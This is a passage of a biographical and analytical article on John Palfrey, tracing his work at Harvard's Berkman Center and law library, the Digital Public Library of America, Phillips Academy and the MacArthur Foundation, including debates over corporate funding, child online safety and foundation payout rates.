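# John Palfrey: from internet law at Harvard to the presidency of the MacArthur Foundation

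## Education, legal training and the Berkman Center, to 2008

John Palfrey (born 1972) is an American lawyer and educator who has been president of the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, in Chicago, since 2019. From 2002 to 2008 he was executive director of the Berkman Center for Internet and Society, a research centre at Harvard Law School now called the Berkman Klein Center. He then ran the law school's library, as vice dean and tenured professor, until 2012, and headed Phillips Academy, a boarding school in Andover, Massachusetts, from then until 2019. From 2012 to 2015 he also chaired the founding board of the Digital Public Library of America, which gives the public a single point of access to the digital collections of many American libraries and archives.

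Palfrey's first field was cyberlaw, the study of how law applies to the internet. It covers copyright, liability for harmful speech, privacy, and who governs the network. Private foundations fund much of this research. A private foundation is a tax-exempt body that makes grants, usually from an endowment given by one donor or family. An endowment is an invested fund whose returns pay for an institution's work; universities and schools also rely partly on endowments. While at Harvard, Palfrey sought grants from foundations, including MacArthur, which he now runs.

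Palfrey's early training had little to do with computers. He earned a degree in the history and literature of America at Harvard College in 1994, a master's degree (MPhil) in historical studies at Cambridge in 1997, and a law degree (JD) at Harvard in 2001. In between, he held political jobs. According to his curriculum vitae, he worked at the New England office of the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1994–1996 and 1999–2000 as special assistant to its administrator, John DeVillars, writing speeches and dealing with the press. In 1997 and 1998 he managed campaigns and raised money for Lois Pines, who was running for attorney general of Massachusetts.

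Palfrey's involvement with the internet began at law school. According to *John Palfrey*, a Berkman Center staff biography from about 2005, he worked at the centre as a student and was a teaching fellow in internet law. He spent 2001–2002 at Ropes & Gray, a Boston law firm, working on intellectual property, internet law and private equity deals. He had also co-founded a venture-backed technology company. The earliest publications he lists are from 2003, so the centre was hiring someone with a year of legal practice and hardly any scholarship. But he had experience of raising money and handling the press, which suited the post rather well.

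### The Berkman Center and its donors

The centre was already established when Palfrey took it over. Its Cyberlaw Clinic, which trains law students in practical legal work, dates from 1999. The executive director set the agenda with the faculty co-directors, oversaw the staff, fellows and students, and managed operations, finance and strategy. Because responsibilities were shared, it is hard to credit any one person with the centre's work, and most of its publications carry several names.

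The Berkman Center's catalogue of Palfrey's work there, *Projects & Tools*, includes a case study of Apple's iTunes store, a draft model law against spam, and a paper on the failed attempt to run elections at ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names. He and the Harvard professors William Fisher and Jonathan Zittrain also wrote a brief to the Supreme Court in *MGM v. Grokster*, the 2005 case on whether companies that distribute file-sharing software can be liable for their users' copying.

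Palfrey says he raised more than $25 million as executive director, which is roughly $4 million a year. The foundations he names include MacArthur, Ford, Hewlett, Mellon, Soros, Omidyar and Bradley, and the companies include Google, Microsoft, eBay, IBM, Oracle, Sun, Lenovo and AOL. Individuals also gave. He does not break the total down by donor, so the technology companies' share is unknown.

The centre's funding matters because some of it came from companies the centre was studying. In 2007, for instance, Palfrey published a chapter on companies that foreign governments ask to carry out censorship and surveillance, a problem Google and Microsoft had both faced. A donor can influence research without dictating its findings, by funding work on one problem and not another. A centre that must keep raising money also has reason to stay on good terms with its donors. Having many donors helps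 because the centre can afford to lose one, but it helps less if most of the companies want the same thing from the law. In 2009, Palfrey had to answer publicly for the centre's corporate funding over a project on child safety.

### Testing for internet filtering

Palfrey was a principal investigator on the OpenNet Initiative, which studied internet filtering, the technical blocking of websites or services, usually by or for a government. A reader in Tehran who cannot open a page does not know whether the state has blocked it, the site has crashed or the connection is bad. The initiative set out to distinguish these causes. It was a joint project from the start. *Professor John Palfrey*, an Oxford Internet Institute profile from his years as a research associate there, lists Toronto, Cambridge and Oxford as the partner universities.

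The test begins with lists of web addresses. One list is the same everywhere, so that researchers can compare countries, and another covers the country's own opposition parties, news sites and banned causes. Someone inside the country runs software that requests each address through a local internet provider. A computer on an unfiltered connection elsewhere requests the same addresses, and the researchers compare the results. A page that loads in both places is open, and one that fails in both is probably down. A page that loads only on the unfiltered connection may be blocked. A notice that the page is forbidden confirms the blocking, but a time-out may be an ordinary network fault, so the researchers need to test the address again.

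The method can detect blocks only on addresses that someone had listed, and only at providers where someone ran the software. It also misses pages that their authors took down out of fear, and governments that let a page load but monitor who reads it.

The partners first published reports on single countries, including China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. In 2008, MIT Press published *Access Denied*, which Palfrey edited with Ronald Deibert, Rafal Rohozinski and Zittrain. The survey behind the book, whose results the partners had announced in May 2007, found signs of filtering in 25 of 41 countries. The partners had picked countries where testers could work safely and where they expected to learn most, so the share can't be applied to the whole world. The survey did show that state filtering went well beyond China and a few others. Palfrey presented evidence on China's methods when he testified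 in Washington in 2005, and he later argued for a code of conduct for the companies involved.

StopBadware, which began in 2006 with backing from Google and other companies, used publicity to combat "badware", meaning viruses, spyware and other software that works against the person whose computer it runs on. The project relied on a network of partner organisations and volunteers to expose such software. Google was helping to pay for a public service that also made its own search results safer to click on.

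### The Internet Safety Technical Task Force

In January 2008 MySpace, then one of the largest social networks, reached an agreement on children's safety with the attorneys general of 49 American states, all but Texas. MySpace agreed to organise a task force "devoted to finding and developing" online safety tools, in the wording that the Berkman Center later published. Many of the attorneys general had already been pressing MySpace and Facebook to verify their users' ages, according to the Technology Liberation Front's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (2009), written by a task force member who opposed any such mandate.

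MySpace created the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, named its members and chose the Berkman Center to run it, with Palfrey as chair. Palfrey said the task force would be independent of the company from its launch in February, according to 6abc's *Harvard creates Internet safety task force*. But in *HLS Professor To Lead Internet Committee*, Jiang wrote in Harvard's student newspaper that Palfrey would lead a committee on internet safety "for the social networking Web site, MySpace". The task force's funding also made it look less independent. Its *Sponsors* page lists nine companies, with MySpace and its owner News Corporation first, and eight of the nine also had seats on the task force.

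The attorneys general had asked how far technology could protect minors. The task force decided that it first had to establish what the dangers were, and this decision led to much of the later dispute. It did no new fieldwork. A board of academics reviewed the existing American research, and Schrock and danah boyd, a co-director of the task force, wrote most of the review. A second board, of technologists, assessed 40 written submissions from vendors and others, which covered age verification, filtering, text analysis and biometrics. Eight leading social networks described their own safety measures.

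*Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), the final report of the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, named bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, as the most frequent threat to minors, online and off. Sexual predation by adults remained a concern, but the cases in the research typically involved teenagers past puberty who knew they were meeting an adult man for sex, not the deceived small children parents had learned to fear for from television. A young person's psychological make-up and family life predicted risk better than their choice of website did.

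The technologists objected to age verification on practical grounds. Systems that check identities against public records work better for adults than for minors, because adults have more records. They can keep some children out of a site for adults, but they cannot restrict a site to children because they cannot reliably recognise a child. An adult who means harm is also unlikely to give a true identity. The task force concluded that such systems did "not appear to offer substantial help" against sexual solicitation, and it advised the attorneys general not to endorse any one technology or set of technologies.

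Several attorneys general criticized the report. Education Week's *Internet Fears Seen as Overblown* (2009) reported that Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had helped create the task force, called its research "outdated and inadequate". He also wanted more specific recommendations. Henry McMaster pulled South Carolina out of the attorneys general's working group. His office's *McMaster Rips Faulty Internet Predator Report* (2009) cited 147 arrests and 66 convictions under a 2004 state law against luring children, including over the internet. Tom Corbett of Pennsylvania called the report "incredibly misleading" and cited 183 arrests in four years.

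*Pennsylvania case study* (Collier, 2009) reports an analysis of the Pennsylvania figure by Nancy Willard, of the Center for Safe and Responsible Internet Use, who had gone through the attorney general's own press releases. Only eight of the 183 cases involved minors. Most of the others were stings in which officers posed as teenagers, 144 of them in chat rooms. The state's investigators had kept decoy profiles on MySpace since November 2006 but had not made one arrest through them. Collier sat on the task force, and Willard conceded that press releases from one state are a limited sample. Even so, the numbers came from the critics' side, and they gave little support to the idea that social networks were where predators found children. Sting arrests show that some adults will try to approach minors, but not how often anyone approaches a real child.

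The charge that the research was old was stronger. Collier, in *AG says ISTTF 'creates false sense of security'* (2009), replied that the academics had gathered everything published up to 2008. Boyd told a Harvard audience in February 2009 that researchers had rechecked their newest data at her request and seen the same pattern. But a recent publication may rest on older cases, and the task force had itself written that much of the research on law-enforcement cases predated the rise of social networks. The attorneys general held better evidence in arrest records that they had not given to the researchers. MySpace also had better evidence, because it had found more than 50,000 convicted sex offenders among its users and had data on how they used the site. Aristotle International, a task force member that sold identity and age checks, complained in a dissent appended to the final report that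 nobody had asked for that data.

Aristotle had a business interest, but its dissent made the best procedural objection anyone raised. The attorneys general had asked for objective criteria for judging safety technologies, and the "MySpace-funded Task Force", as Aristotle called it, had replied only that such criteria would be useful to develop. Parry Aftab of WiredSafety, another member, agreed with the conclusions but doubted that reaching them had required a year's work.

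The task force's private funding raised the question of whether its sponsors had paid for the outcome. Scientific American's *Social networking pedophilia* noted that many members would have had to invest in the technology if the task force had called for it. Palfrey was asked about the funding at the February talk. According to the rough notes in Weinberger (2009), *[berkman] Internet Safety Technical Task Force*, he replied that he had not earned a penny from the report, had written it on top of his job, and had no motive except to protect his own children. His reply answered the concern about personal gain but did not address the centre's funding.

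Other facts are stronger evidence of the task force's independence. It printed members' dissents with the report and stated that the document was not a consensus. The academic studies it reviewed did not depend on the companies' submissions. At the same talk, Palfrey argued for narrowing Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and said that MySpace should have had to face a lawsuit by a girl whom a predator had harmed. No sponsor with a social network to defend would have wanted him to say that. The arrangement was still a poor one, because a company under pressure from prosecutors chose who would lead the task force and helped pay for it, so even a sound report was bound to look suspect.

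### "Born Digital" and the digital natives

Palfrey's views on that lawsuit came out of *Born Digital*, which he had published in 2008 with the Swiss legal scholar Urs Gasser. The book describes "digital natives", its term for people born after 1980 who had grown up with networked technology and knew how to use it. Palfrey and Gasser argued that these people form friendships, handle information and think about privacy differently from their elders, and that parents and teachers need to understand the difference before trying to regulate it. They looked first to families, schools and companies for remedies and treated punitive law as a last resort. The book appeared in ten languages.

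Researchers had already begun to question the idea of a digital generation. Sue Bennett, Karl Maton and Lisa Kervin reviewed the research in 2008 and found little evidence that young people as a group had special skills or learned differently. They compared the debate to a moral panic. Eszter Hargittai, a sociologist, surveyed more than a thousand first-year students at the University of Illinois at Chicago, nearly all of the same age and all used to being online. Their skills varied widely, though they should have been similar if birth date made someone a digital native. Students whose parents had more education tended to know more.

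Palfrey and Gasser replied in 2011 with an article called "Reclaiming an Awkward Term". They kept the phrase "digital natives" but limited it to people with access and skills, rather than everybody born after a certain year. In the same year they wrote for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, about the divides among young people online. The narrower definition fits Hargittai's results, but it weakens their argument considerably. If access and skill make someone a digital native, the 1980 cutoff explains very little, and the gap between richer and poorer children deserves at least as much attention as the gap between children and their parents. By the end of 2011, Hargittai and Palfrey had co-written a study of why parents help their children lie about their age to join Facebook. In 2025 they published a book together about older people online.

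## The law library, the Digital Public Library of America and Phillips Academy, 2008 to 2019

In April 2008 Elena Kagan, then dean of Harvard Law School and now a Supreme Court justice, gave Palfrey a tenured professorship and put him in charge of the school's library. He was not a librarian. He succeeded Harry Martin, who had headed the library for 27 years. In the school's announcement, Kagan cited Palfrey's understanding of digital technology and his experience leading research institutions. The library was the largest academic law library in the world, with about 2 million volumes. Palfrey puts its staff at roughly 100, while the school's magazine, the Harvard Law Bulletin (2010), put it at about 90.

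### Reorganising the law library

The law school had just changed its curriculum to make more room for international law, other disciplines and statistical research, and Kagan commissioned an outside review of the library. According to the Harvard Law Bulletin, that review became the main blueprint for the reorganisation. To carry out the reorganisation, Palfrey scrapped the organisation chart and asked a committee of nine staff members to design a new one. Every employee then named the unit they wanted to work in, as a first step towards reassigning jobs. Palfrey described all this to a class of academic librarians in August 2010. The Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Digital Future of Academic Libraries Focus of PPE Institute* (2010) attributes the reorganisation partly to internal problems at the library.

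The committee reported in April 2009. The library then hired two full-time statisticians, one for the faculty and one for students, which was unusual for a library. A student studying disability lawsuits could get help testing whether an advocate's expertise affected the outcome. The library also put more effort into open access, meaning free online copies of scholarly articles. Palfrey argued that law professors write for journals without expecting payment, and that publishers then charge the professors' own libraries to buy the work back. The faculty had adopted an open access policy in 2008, and the librarian responsible went from spending a fifth of her time on it to four-fifths. In 2010 Harvard's online repository still held fairly few law articles.

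The library had once tried to collect everything on law in every language, but publishers were issuing more each year and charging more for it. Palfrey's staff wrote the library's first collection policy. They stopped buying the laws of countries such as Switzerland, which readers could easily get elsewhere, and concentrated on countries with unstable governments or too little money to preserve their own laws. A new in-house laboratory began work on software for browsing the shelves on a screen. Staff could spend a fifth of their time in other parts of the library, an idea borrowed from Google, and more than half did.

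The choice to stop buying Swiss law makes sense only if some other library keeps it. In *Cornerstones of Law Libraries for an Era of Digital-Plus*, Palfrey (2010) tried to work out how libraries could divide this work. By "digital-plus" he meant a period in which authors create nearly all new work in digital form, while print survives for reading, for rare material and as a backup. Under his scheme, each legislature would publish a certified version of its laws free online and take responsibility for preserving them. Some libraries would hold spare copies, on paper and on disk, and libraries in one country could back up the laws of another in case of upheaval. Librarians would spend less effort on collecting primary law and more on helping people find and understand it. Palfrey called for "radical collaboration", a phrase he took from James Neal, the head of Columbia University's library,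 and wanted libraries to stop competing over the size of their collections.

He acknowledged the obstacles. A 2007 survey by the American Association of Law Libraries had found that states were posting their laws online in forms that nobody could adequately authenticate. The federal courts charged readers by the page for access to their records. It was unclear who would pay for permanent public repositories, and governments that hide their laws from their citizens had no reason to join. The article describes a good system better than it explains how to get legislatures and courts to build one.

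The Library Innovation Lab made some progress on its own. Its *Our Work* lists a system for sharing library data and StackLife, a visual way to browse Harvard's library holdings. In 2018, six years after Palfrey left, the lab put online more than six million American court decisions that the library had scanned from its printed volumes. Jonathan Zittrain and his staff did that work, but it was close to what Palfrey had been asking for.

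Staff seem to have taken the reorganisation fairly well, though the best evidence is that they preferred it to a university-wide one. In January 2012 the managers of Harvard's 73-library system told employees that the workforce would shrink, but could not say whose jobs would go. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard library restructuring presages smaller workforce*, people compared this unfavourably with the law library's process, which staff had led. A case study by Harvard's education school found that many law library employees considered the university-wide process "closed" and "dark". One staff member told the magazine that the university was missing Palfrey's vision and enthusiasm.

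Palfrey, however, had helped plan the unpopular reorganisation. He had served on the university's library task force and on the group that planned how to carry out its recommendations, and the same staff member said he had done much to promote the change before announcing that he was leaving. A committee of nine could also represent a staff of 100 far more easily than a staff of 1,200. When he left, the law school divided his job between Zittrain, as vice dean, and Suzanne Wones, as acting executive director. Some of the library's divisions moved into shared university services, Bailin reported in *Law School Appoints New Library Leaders*, but the laboratory stayed.

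### The Digital Public Library of America

The idea of a national digital library came from Robert Darnton, a historian of books who directed Harvard's university library. Google was scanning millions of library books and had proposed a legal settlement with authors and publishers that would have let it sell access to many of the books. Darnton wanted a free, public alternative. He brought together librarians, scholars and foundation officers at Harvard in October 2010, and the Berkman Center became the project's first host. Palfrey chaired the steering committee from then until 2012.

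The project needed money and a design that hundreds of institutions would accept. Palfrey says he "collaboratively raised and managed" more than $8 million in grants from the Sloan Foundation, Arcadia and others. Maura Marx ran the planning office. When the Digital Public Library of America (DPLA) became an independent organisation, Palfrey was the founding chair of its board, but by then he was also running a boarding school. Dan Cohen, its first executive director, and a small staff ran it through its launch and early growth. Darnton supplied the idea and much of the public argument for it, while Palfrey's main contribution was turning a widely supported proposal into an organisation with a board and a budget.

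DPLA collects metadata, the catalogue records that describe each item, from libraries, archives and museums, which mostly keep the scans themselves. Readers can search the records through one website, and outside developers can build their own tools on them through one programming interface. The records arrive through hubs. Very large institutions, such as the National Archives, send in their own, while service hubs gather records from smaller institutions in a state or region. One service hub, the Minnesota Digital Library, has handled records for about 450,000 items from almost 200 institutions.

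Suppose a county museum in Texas has a photograph of a cotton gin taken in 1936. A volunteer scans it, puts the scan online and writes a record giving its title, date, place, photographer and rights, with a link to the scan. The Texas service hub harvests the record, as Texas Digital Library's *How DPLA Works* explains, and converts it to DPLA's standard. For instance, the hub may have to move the photographer's name from a field called "photographer" to one called "creator". The hub then sends the record to DPLA, which adds it to its index. A student in Ohio who searches for cotton gins sees the photograph listed with others from Georgia and Mississippi, and the link takes her to the full image in Texas.

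This design is cheap because nobody has to move or store millions of large files in one place, and it leaves the museum in control of its collection. But if the volunteer typed the wrong date, the student may never find the picture. If the museum's website goes down, she can still read DPLA's description but may not be able to see the photograph.

Copyright kept DPLA from offering much of what people go to a public library for. In October 2011 Palfrey told the *Boston Globe* that the library would contain "everything we can get our hands on", but the law prevented it from including most twentieth-century books. In 2013 anyone could freely copy American books published before 1923. Many later books were free too, because their owners had not renewed the copyright, but somebody had to check each title. For others, nobody could find the owner to ask for permission. DPLA avoided some of these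 problems by describing items and linking to them instead of copying them, but a link was useful only if the library holding the item could lawfully put it online. DPLA was therefore strong in photographs, letters, maps and old books, but had little for readers who wanted recent novels.

DPLA opened in April 2013 with 2.4 million items from about 500 institutions. It cancelled a celebration planned at the Boston Public Library, a few steps from the finish line of the Boston Marathon, after the bombing there that week. Within a few years it had more than 15 million items from over 2,000 institutions, and by March 2026 it had over 50 million items, according to Cleveland Public Library and DPLA's *New Partnership for National Digital Archive* (2026). An item can be anything from a postcard to a whole book, so these totals are a better measure of how many institutions took part than of how much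 there is to read. DPLA has just over two million users a year, or about 5,500 a day, according to the same announcement. That is useful traffic for local archives that few people outside the county would otherwise visit, but small for a library meant to serve the whole country.

Money was a harder problem for DPLA than technology. In November 2018, three years after Palfrey left the chair, DPLA laid off six of its small staff and appeared to be turning towards ebooks, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Learning Lessons from DPLA* (2018). Its leaders said they had to reorganise to secure its long-term future. infoDOCKET's *DPLA Posts Update and FAQ About Recent Changes, Future Plans* (2018) recorded 276 signatures on a letter of concern to the board. Because libraries can license ebooks from publishers, ebooks would have filled the gap left by copyright, but many partners had joined DPLA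 to share their historical collections.

In March 2026 DPLA announced that the Cleveland Public Library would lead the project from July, with $3.25 million from the Sloan, Mellon, Ford and MacArthur foundations (Price, 2026, *Cleveland Public Library and Digital Public Library (DPLA) Formally Announce New Partnership*). MacArthur, which Palfrey now runs, is therefore helping to pay for an organisation he helped to found. DPLA had also waived its hubs' membership dues for 2026 (Byrd-McDevitt, 2026, *DPLA Update*). The collection has grown, but thirteen years after its launch DPLA still needed foundation money to get through a change of management.

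### "BiblioTech" and the case for public libraries

Palfrey had told the librarians in 2010 that Google and Amazon were "eating the lunch of libraries". He developed the point in *BiblioTech* (2015), which he has called a love letter to libraries. A company that organises information does so for profit and can change its prices or drop a service that no longer pays. A public library has a duty to serve people who will never be profitable customers and to keep material that hardly anyone currently wants. Palfrey argued that if libraries fail to move into digital work, companies will take over their role without those duties. He wanted libraries to build shared digital systems and keep their buildings as places to study and get help. When he presented the book at the Berkman Center, he said libraries were threatened by the growth of digital-only material and the decline of public funding.

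The librarian Barbara Fister, reviewing the book for *Inside Higher Ed*, recommended it to people outside her profession. But the heads of the state library agencies had already objected to its remedy in 2011, when they asked Palfrey's steering committee to take the word "public" out of DPLA's name. They feared that a town council looking for savings would decide that a national website could replace the local branch. The committee kept the name. The worry was reasonable, because a branch also offers story hours, computers and a warm room, and DPLA could not even supply recent books. Palfrey agreed that the buildings mattered, but a council could use his case for digital libraries to save money and ignore his case for buildings. DPLA's finances also weaken it as a model. Grants free a library from the market, but it has to keep persuading foundations, instead of taxpayers, to fund it.

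### Phillips Academy and need-blind admission

In 2012 Palfrey became head of Phillips Academy, usually called Andover after its town. He had been a pupil at its rival, Phillips Exeter. By his account, Andover had over 1,100 students, more than 500 faculty and staff, an operating budget of $120 million and an endowment of over $1 billion. He also taught American history and a seminar called "Hacking", and from 2014 he chaired the board of the Knight Foundation.

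Andover's admission policy is need-blind, meaning that the school chooses students without considering whether their families can pay. Most private schools set a budget for financial aid and, when it runs out, begin to prefer applicants who do not need any. A need-blind school cannot limit its spending this way, and it learns what a class will cost only after choosing it. Andover also undertakes to give each admitted student enough aid to attend, without which the policy would do little for students whose families cannot pay.

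A very large endowment makes this possible. If the fee is $50,000 and a family can afford $10,000, the school has to find the other $40,000 every year. If it spends 5 percent of its endowment annually, a common rate, it needs $800,000 invested to support that one place permanently, and $160 million to support 200 of them. At the same rate, an endowment of $1 billion provides $50 million a year, or about two-fifths of Andover's budget. That budget came to about $109,000 per student, well above the fee, so the endowment and other gifts were subsidising rich families as well as poor ones. A fall in the markets makes the policy harder to afford, because it shrinks the endowment and leaves more families needing help.

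The trustees adopted need-blind admission in 2007 under Palfrey's predecessor, Barbara Landis Chase, who kept it going through the financial crisis that followed. Palfrey deserves credit for maintaining it for seven more years. Admirers of his headship have said that Andover was then the only school of its kind with such a policy. That was a fair claim about the big New England boarding schools, though Roxbury Latin, a boys' day school in Boston, was also need-blind. Exeter has since become need-blind too, under a policy it announced in 2021.

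Applications reached a record in Palfrey's years, and the yield, the share of admitted students who enrol, reached a record 86 percent. But a famous school that offers generous aid, as Andover does, would attract students under many heads. Official accounts also credit his headship with doubling the number of faculty of colour. He had made diversity in hiring a priority, but if the number was low to begin with, doubling it may have added only a handful of teachers.

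Palfrey continued his interest in research and technology by starting the Tang Institute at the school. The institute is named after Oscar Tang, an alumnus and donor, and gives teachers time and money to try new courses and methods. Andover's small classes and carefully selected students make such experiments easier, but they also mean that a method that works there may not work in an ordinary public school.

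In August 2016 Palfrey and Peter Currie, the president of the trustees, wrote to the school community about an outside investigation that had found sexual misconduct towards students by former faculty members in the 1970s and 1980s.

### "Safe Spaces, Brave Spaces"

Palfrey's last book at Andover, *Safe Spaces, Brave Spaces* (2017), grew out of arguments at American schools and universities over offensive speakers, racist incidents and protests. Palfrey thought a school could both welcome minority students and protect free speech, though many people assumed it had to choose. Minorities have relied on free expression to win their rights, he argued, and a debate that frightens some people into silence is not fully free. A diverse school also gives its students more views to argue with.

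Palfrey wanted schools to offer two kinds of setting. In a safe space, such as a club for gay students, people can talk without having to defend who they are. A brave space, such as a classroom, is for the pursuit of truth, and students should expect to hear things there that upset them. He supported a strong but not absolute presumption in favor of free expression, and would let a school restrict speech that seriously harms its members. As a private school, Andover had more freedom to do this than a public school, because the First Amendment binds only the government.

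Defenders of free speech distrust that exception. Once a school can punish speech for the harm it does, its administrators must decide what counts as harm, and they will face pressure to widen the definition whenever students complain. The University of Chicago had taken a harder line in 2016, when its dean of students told new undergraduates that it did not condone "intellectual safe spaces".

The objection from the other side is that bravery is harder for some students than for others. When a class debates whether immigrants belong in the country, a pupil from an immigrant family has to discuss her own family in what is only an exercise for a classmate. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had argued in 2012 that hate speech undermines its targets' assurance that others accept them as equals, and people without that assurance may stop speaking. This is worse at a boarding school, where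 pupils who argue in class go back to the same dormitory at night. Palfrey's answer was to give such students safe spaces as well, which help them recover from a bad debate but do not make the debate more equal.

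## Running the MacArthur Foundation since 2019

The MacArthur Foundation spends the returns on a fortune that John D. MacArthur made in insurance. It is best known to the public for its fellowships, or "genius grants", which pay each winner $800,000 over five years with no application and no conditions. About 25 people win one each year, which costs the foundation about $20 million. Its charitable budget was already more than twenty times that before Palfrey raised it, and most of the money goes to non-profit organisations.

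In March 2019 the board named Palfrey the foundation's sixth president, to start in September. He had spent years asking foundations for money and had also helped to run one, the Knight Foundation, which concentrates on journalism. He joined its board in 2011 and became chair in 2014. Knight had about $2.5 billion and gave away about $125 million a year. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *John Palfrey Named New MacArthur President* (2019), he had also judged the first round of 100&Change, MacArthur's competition for a single $100 million grant, and had sat on its science advisory committee and on the confidential committee that chooses the fellows. The trustees already knew him, and one of them, Martha Minow, had been dean of Harvard Law School while he ran its library.

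Vincent Robinson, who runs an executive search firm, objected within a week. In *MacArthur's Choice of a White Man With a Pedigree* (2019), published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he wrote that MacArthur had "doubled down on pedigree" by picking the head of a famous prep school who was also a descendant of Theodore Roosevelt. Robinson said he had no quarrel with Palfrey personally, but he criticized large foundations for talking about racial equity while choosing leaders from the same background, and then blaming a shortage of candidates. He gave the counter-example of Nicole Taylor, whom a California community foundation hired as its leader in 2007 although she had never led one. Eleven years later she was chosen to run the country's largest community foundation. Robinson disclosed that his firm had placed Taylor in the first job, so the example also promoted his business.

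In Inside Philanthropy's *How John Palfrey Is Leading MacArthur Into a New Era of Philanthropy* (2023), Palfrey accepted that the concern was fair and asked people to judge him by his actions and results. By then MacArthur's board was more racially diverse than ever, though Palfrey had said in 2021 that significant change at the foundation predated him. His reply doesn't really meet the objection, because the board could have chosen a good president from the usual background without searching widely. Robinson told Inside Philanthropy that he was still waiting to see how MacArthur would conduct its next search.

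### Payout and the wish to last forever

American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5 percent of its assets each year on its charitable purpose. The share it spends is called its payout. Grants make up most of the payout, but a foundation can also count some loans and investments and the cost of running its charitable programmes. In 2025, grants made up $538 million of MacArthur's $647 million total.

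Most foundations stay near the minimum, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually*. Palfrey explained the usual reasoning in *Six Hard Questions about 'Set it at Six'* (2025). A foundation that intends to last forever needs investment returns that cover its spending and inflation, and over long periods a balanced portfolio has earned enough to support spending of about 5 percent.

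An endowment of $9 billion, close to MacArthur's, pays out $450 million a year at 5 percent and $540 million at 6 percent. If investments return 8 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, the fund keeps its buying power indefinitely with a 5 percent payout and loses about 1 percent of it each year with 6 percent. Two years at the higher rate would give non-profits an extra $180 million and leave the fund smaller by about the same amount in today's money. If the foundation then went back to 5 percent, it would have about $9 million less to spend every year. If it stayed at 6 percent permanently, it would spend more each year than at 5 percent for about the first 18 years, and less after that.

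Palfrey argued that a dollar achieves more in a crisis, when it might keep a vital organisation from closing. He conceded that some foundations that spent heavily during the Great Recession are smaller today as a result, but thought the good they did then mattered more.

MacArthur's accounts suggest that it had room to spend. According to the foundation's *Investments*, its assets grew by almost half, from $6.2 billion in 2015 to $9.2 billion in 2024, while American consumer prices rose by about a third. The stock market did unusually well in those years, and a foundation that planned on similar returns continuing would be taking a risk.

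### The social bonds of 2020

Palfrey first raised spending during the pandemic. By May 2020 the portfolio had lost about 10 percent for the year and stood at $6 billion. MacArthur did not want to sell investments in a bad market, so that summer it borrowed $125 million by selling social bonds, whose issuer commits to spending the money on a social purpose. The bonds were ten-year, taxable and unsecured, with Moody's top rating, Aaa, according to The Bond Buyer's *Coronavirus draws MacArthur Foundation into bond market to fund grants*. MacArthur could make the grants quickly, leave the endowment invested and repay the bondholders from it under a ten-year plan. The Ford, Kellogg, Mellon and Doris Duke foundations joined it in pledging up to $1.7 billion in extra grants.

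MacArthur paid less than 1.3 percent interest on the bonds, or about $1.6 million a year. Palfrey called them "a good trade" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacArthur Issues $80 Million in Grants From Its Bond Offering* (2021), and so far he has been right. At the returns MacArthur has published, $125 million in the portfolio at the end of 2020 would have grown to about $172 million by the end of 2024, despite a 9 percent loss in 2022. Interest over those four years came to less than $7 million. But MacArthur was investing with borrowed money, and if markets had kept falling, it would have had a smaller endowment as well as the debt.

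Critics at the time said that foundations should have drawn on their endowments instead of enriching Wall Street underwriters. Underwriting was a minor issue for MacArthur, whose issuance costs were only about $951,000. The criticism about the endowment was stronger, because MacArthur could have made the same grants without borrowing. Moody's estimated that it had enough readily available money to cover six years of operating expenses.

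The bonds paid for the Equitable Recovery initiative. Its first 24 grants, totalling $40 million, focused on voter mobilisation, election protection, anti-Black racism and Native Americans affected by Covid-19. Roughly $80 million more followed in July 2021, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$80 Million To Advance Racial and Ethnic Justice*: $36 million for racial justice, $22 million for public health and the pandemic, $16 million for Indigenous self-determination and $5 million for housing that could keep people out of jail. The Obama Foundation received $5 million, and a coalition seeking reparations for slavery received $1.5 million for work other than lobbying.

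*Aiming to Disrupt* (2021), MacArthur's review of the initiative's first year, reported that some 63 percent of recipients had never had a MacArthur grant before. It acknowledged that organisations outside the networks of MacArthur's advisers and fellow funders had no way to apply, and that staff volunteers took on much more work without clear roles. It also reported that 83 percent of the organisations answering a survey were led by people of colour or identified as such. That was 43 organisations, so only about 52 replied. The initiative had funded 115, though the survey did not cover some that were abroad.

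### "Set it at Six"

In February 2025, after the Trump administration cut federal funding for non-profits, MacArthur promised a payout of at least 6 percent for 2025 and 2026. Palfrey named the policy "Set it at Six" and asked other foundations to copy it. He told Fortune (2025) that foundations had historically given more when the stock market rose and less when it fell, and that they should instead respond to need.

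MacArthur spent well over what it had promised. It had budgeted $457 million for 2025, a payout of 5 percent, and spent an estimated $647 million, or 7.1 percent, according to Palfrey's *Transparency for Accountability* (2026). The approved budget for 2026 was $622 million, a payout of 6.5 percent, but the MacArthur Foundation's *FAQ* (2026) shows that grants were to fall 10 percent from 2025, to $484 million. Loans and other investments that count towards payout were to rise from $28 million to $46 million. Even without them, MacArthur planned to reach 6 percent.

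In 2026 MacArthur extended the 6 percent floor through 2028. The announcement, which Giving Compass reprinted in part, puts the extra spending at about $190 million over 2027 and 2028, if investments perform as projected. MacArthur spent that much above its budget in 2025 alone, so meeting the new commitment is easier than matching its 2025 spending.

Palfrey calculated that if every American foundation raised its payout from 5 to 6 percent, non-profits would gain $20 billion a year. But governments give non-profits about $303 billion a year, according to a figure he quotes, and he agreed that private money cannot fill the gap. Cohn (2026), in *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity*, reported that the largest foundations were only just exceeding 5 percent.

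Other foundations have gone further than MacArthur. The much smaller Marguerite Casey Foundation drew on its endowment to give $130 million in 2025 and plans to give at least $500 million over the next decade. Its president, Carmen Rojas, described the alternative as being "investment firms that do 5% charity work". Palfrey has praised foundations that pay out 10 percent or more, and has asked why a foundation that believes there is an emergency would hold back 94 percent of its assets. His answer is that 6 percent balances the need against the trustees' duty to keep MacArthur going. He also raised payout when most endowments were at or near record highs, which is easier than giving more while the endowment is shrinking.

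### Impact investments and fossil fuels

A foundation can also make impact investments, which are loans or investments meant to serve a social purpose and return the money. If MacArthur lends $10 million to a fund that finances affordable housing, for instance, it can lend the same money to another borrower once the fund repays it. MacArthur looks for projects that ordinary investors consider too risky, unprofitable or new, and it accepts that some will earn less than market returns.

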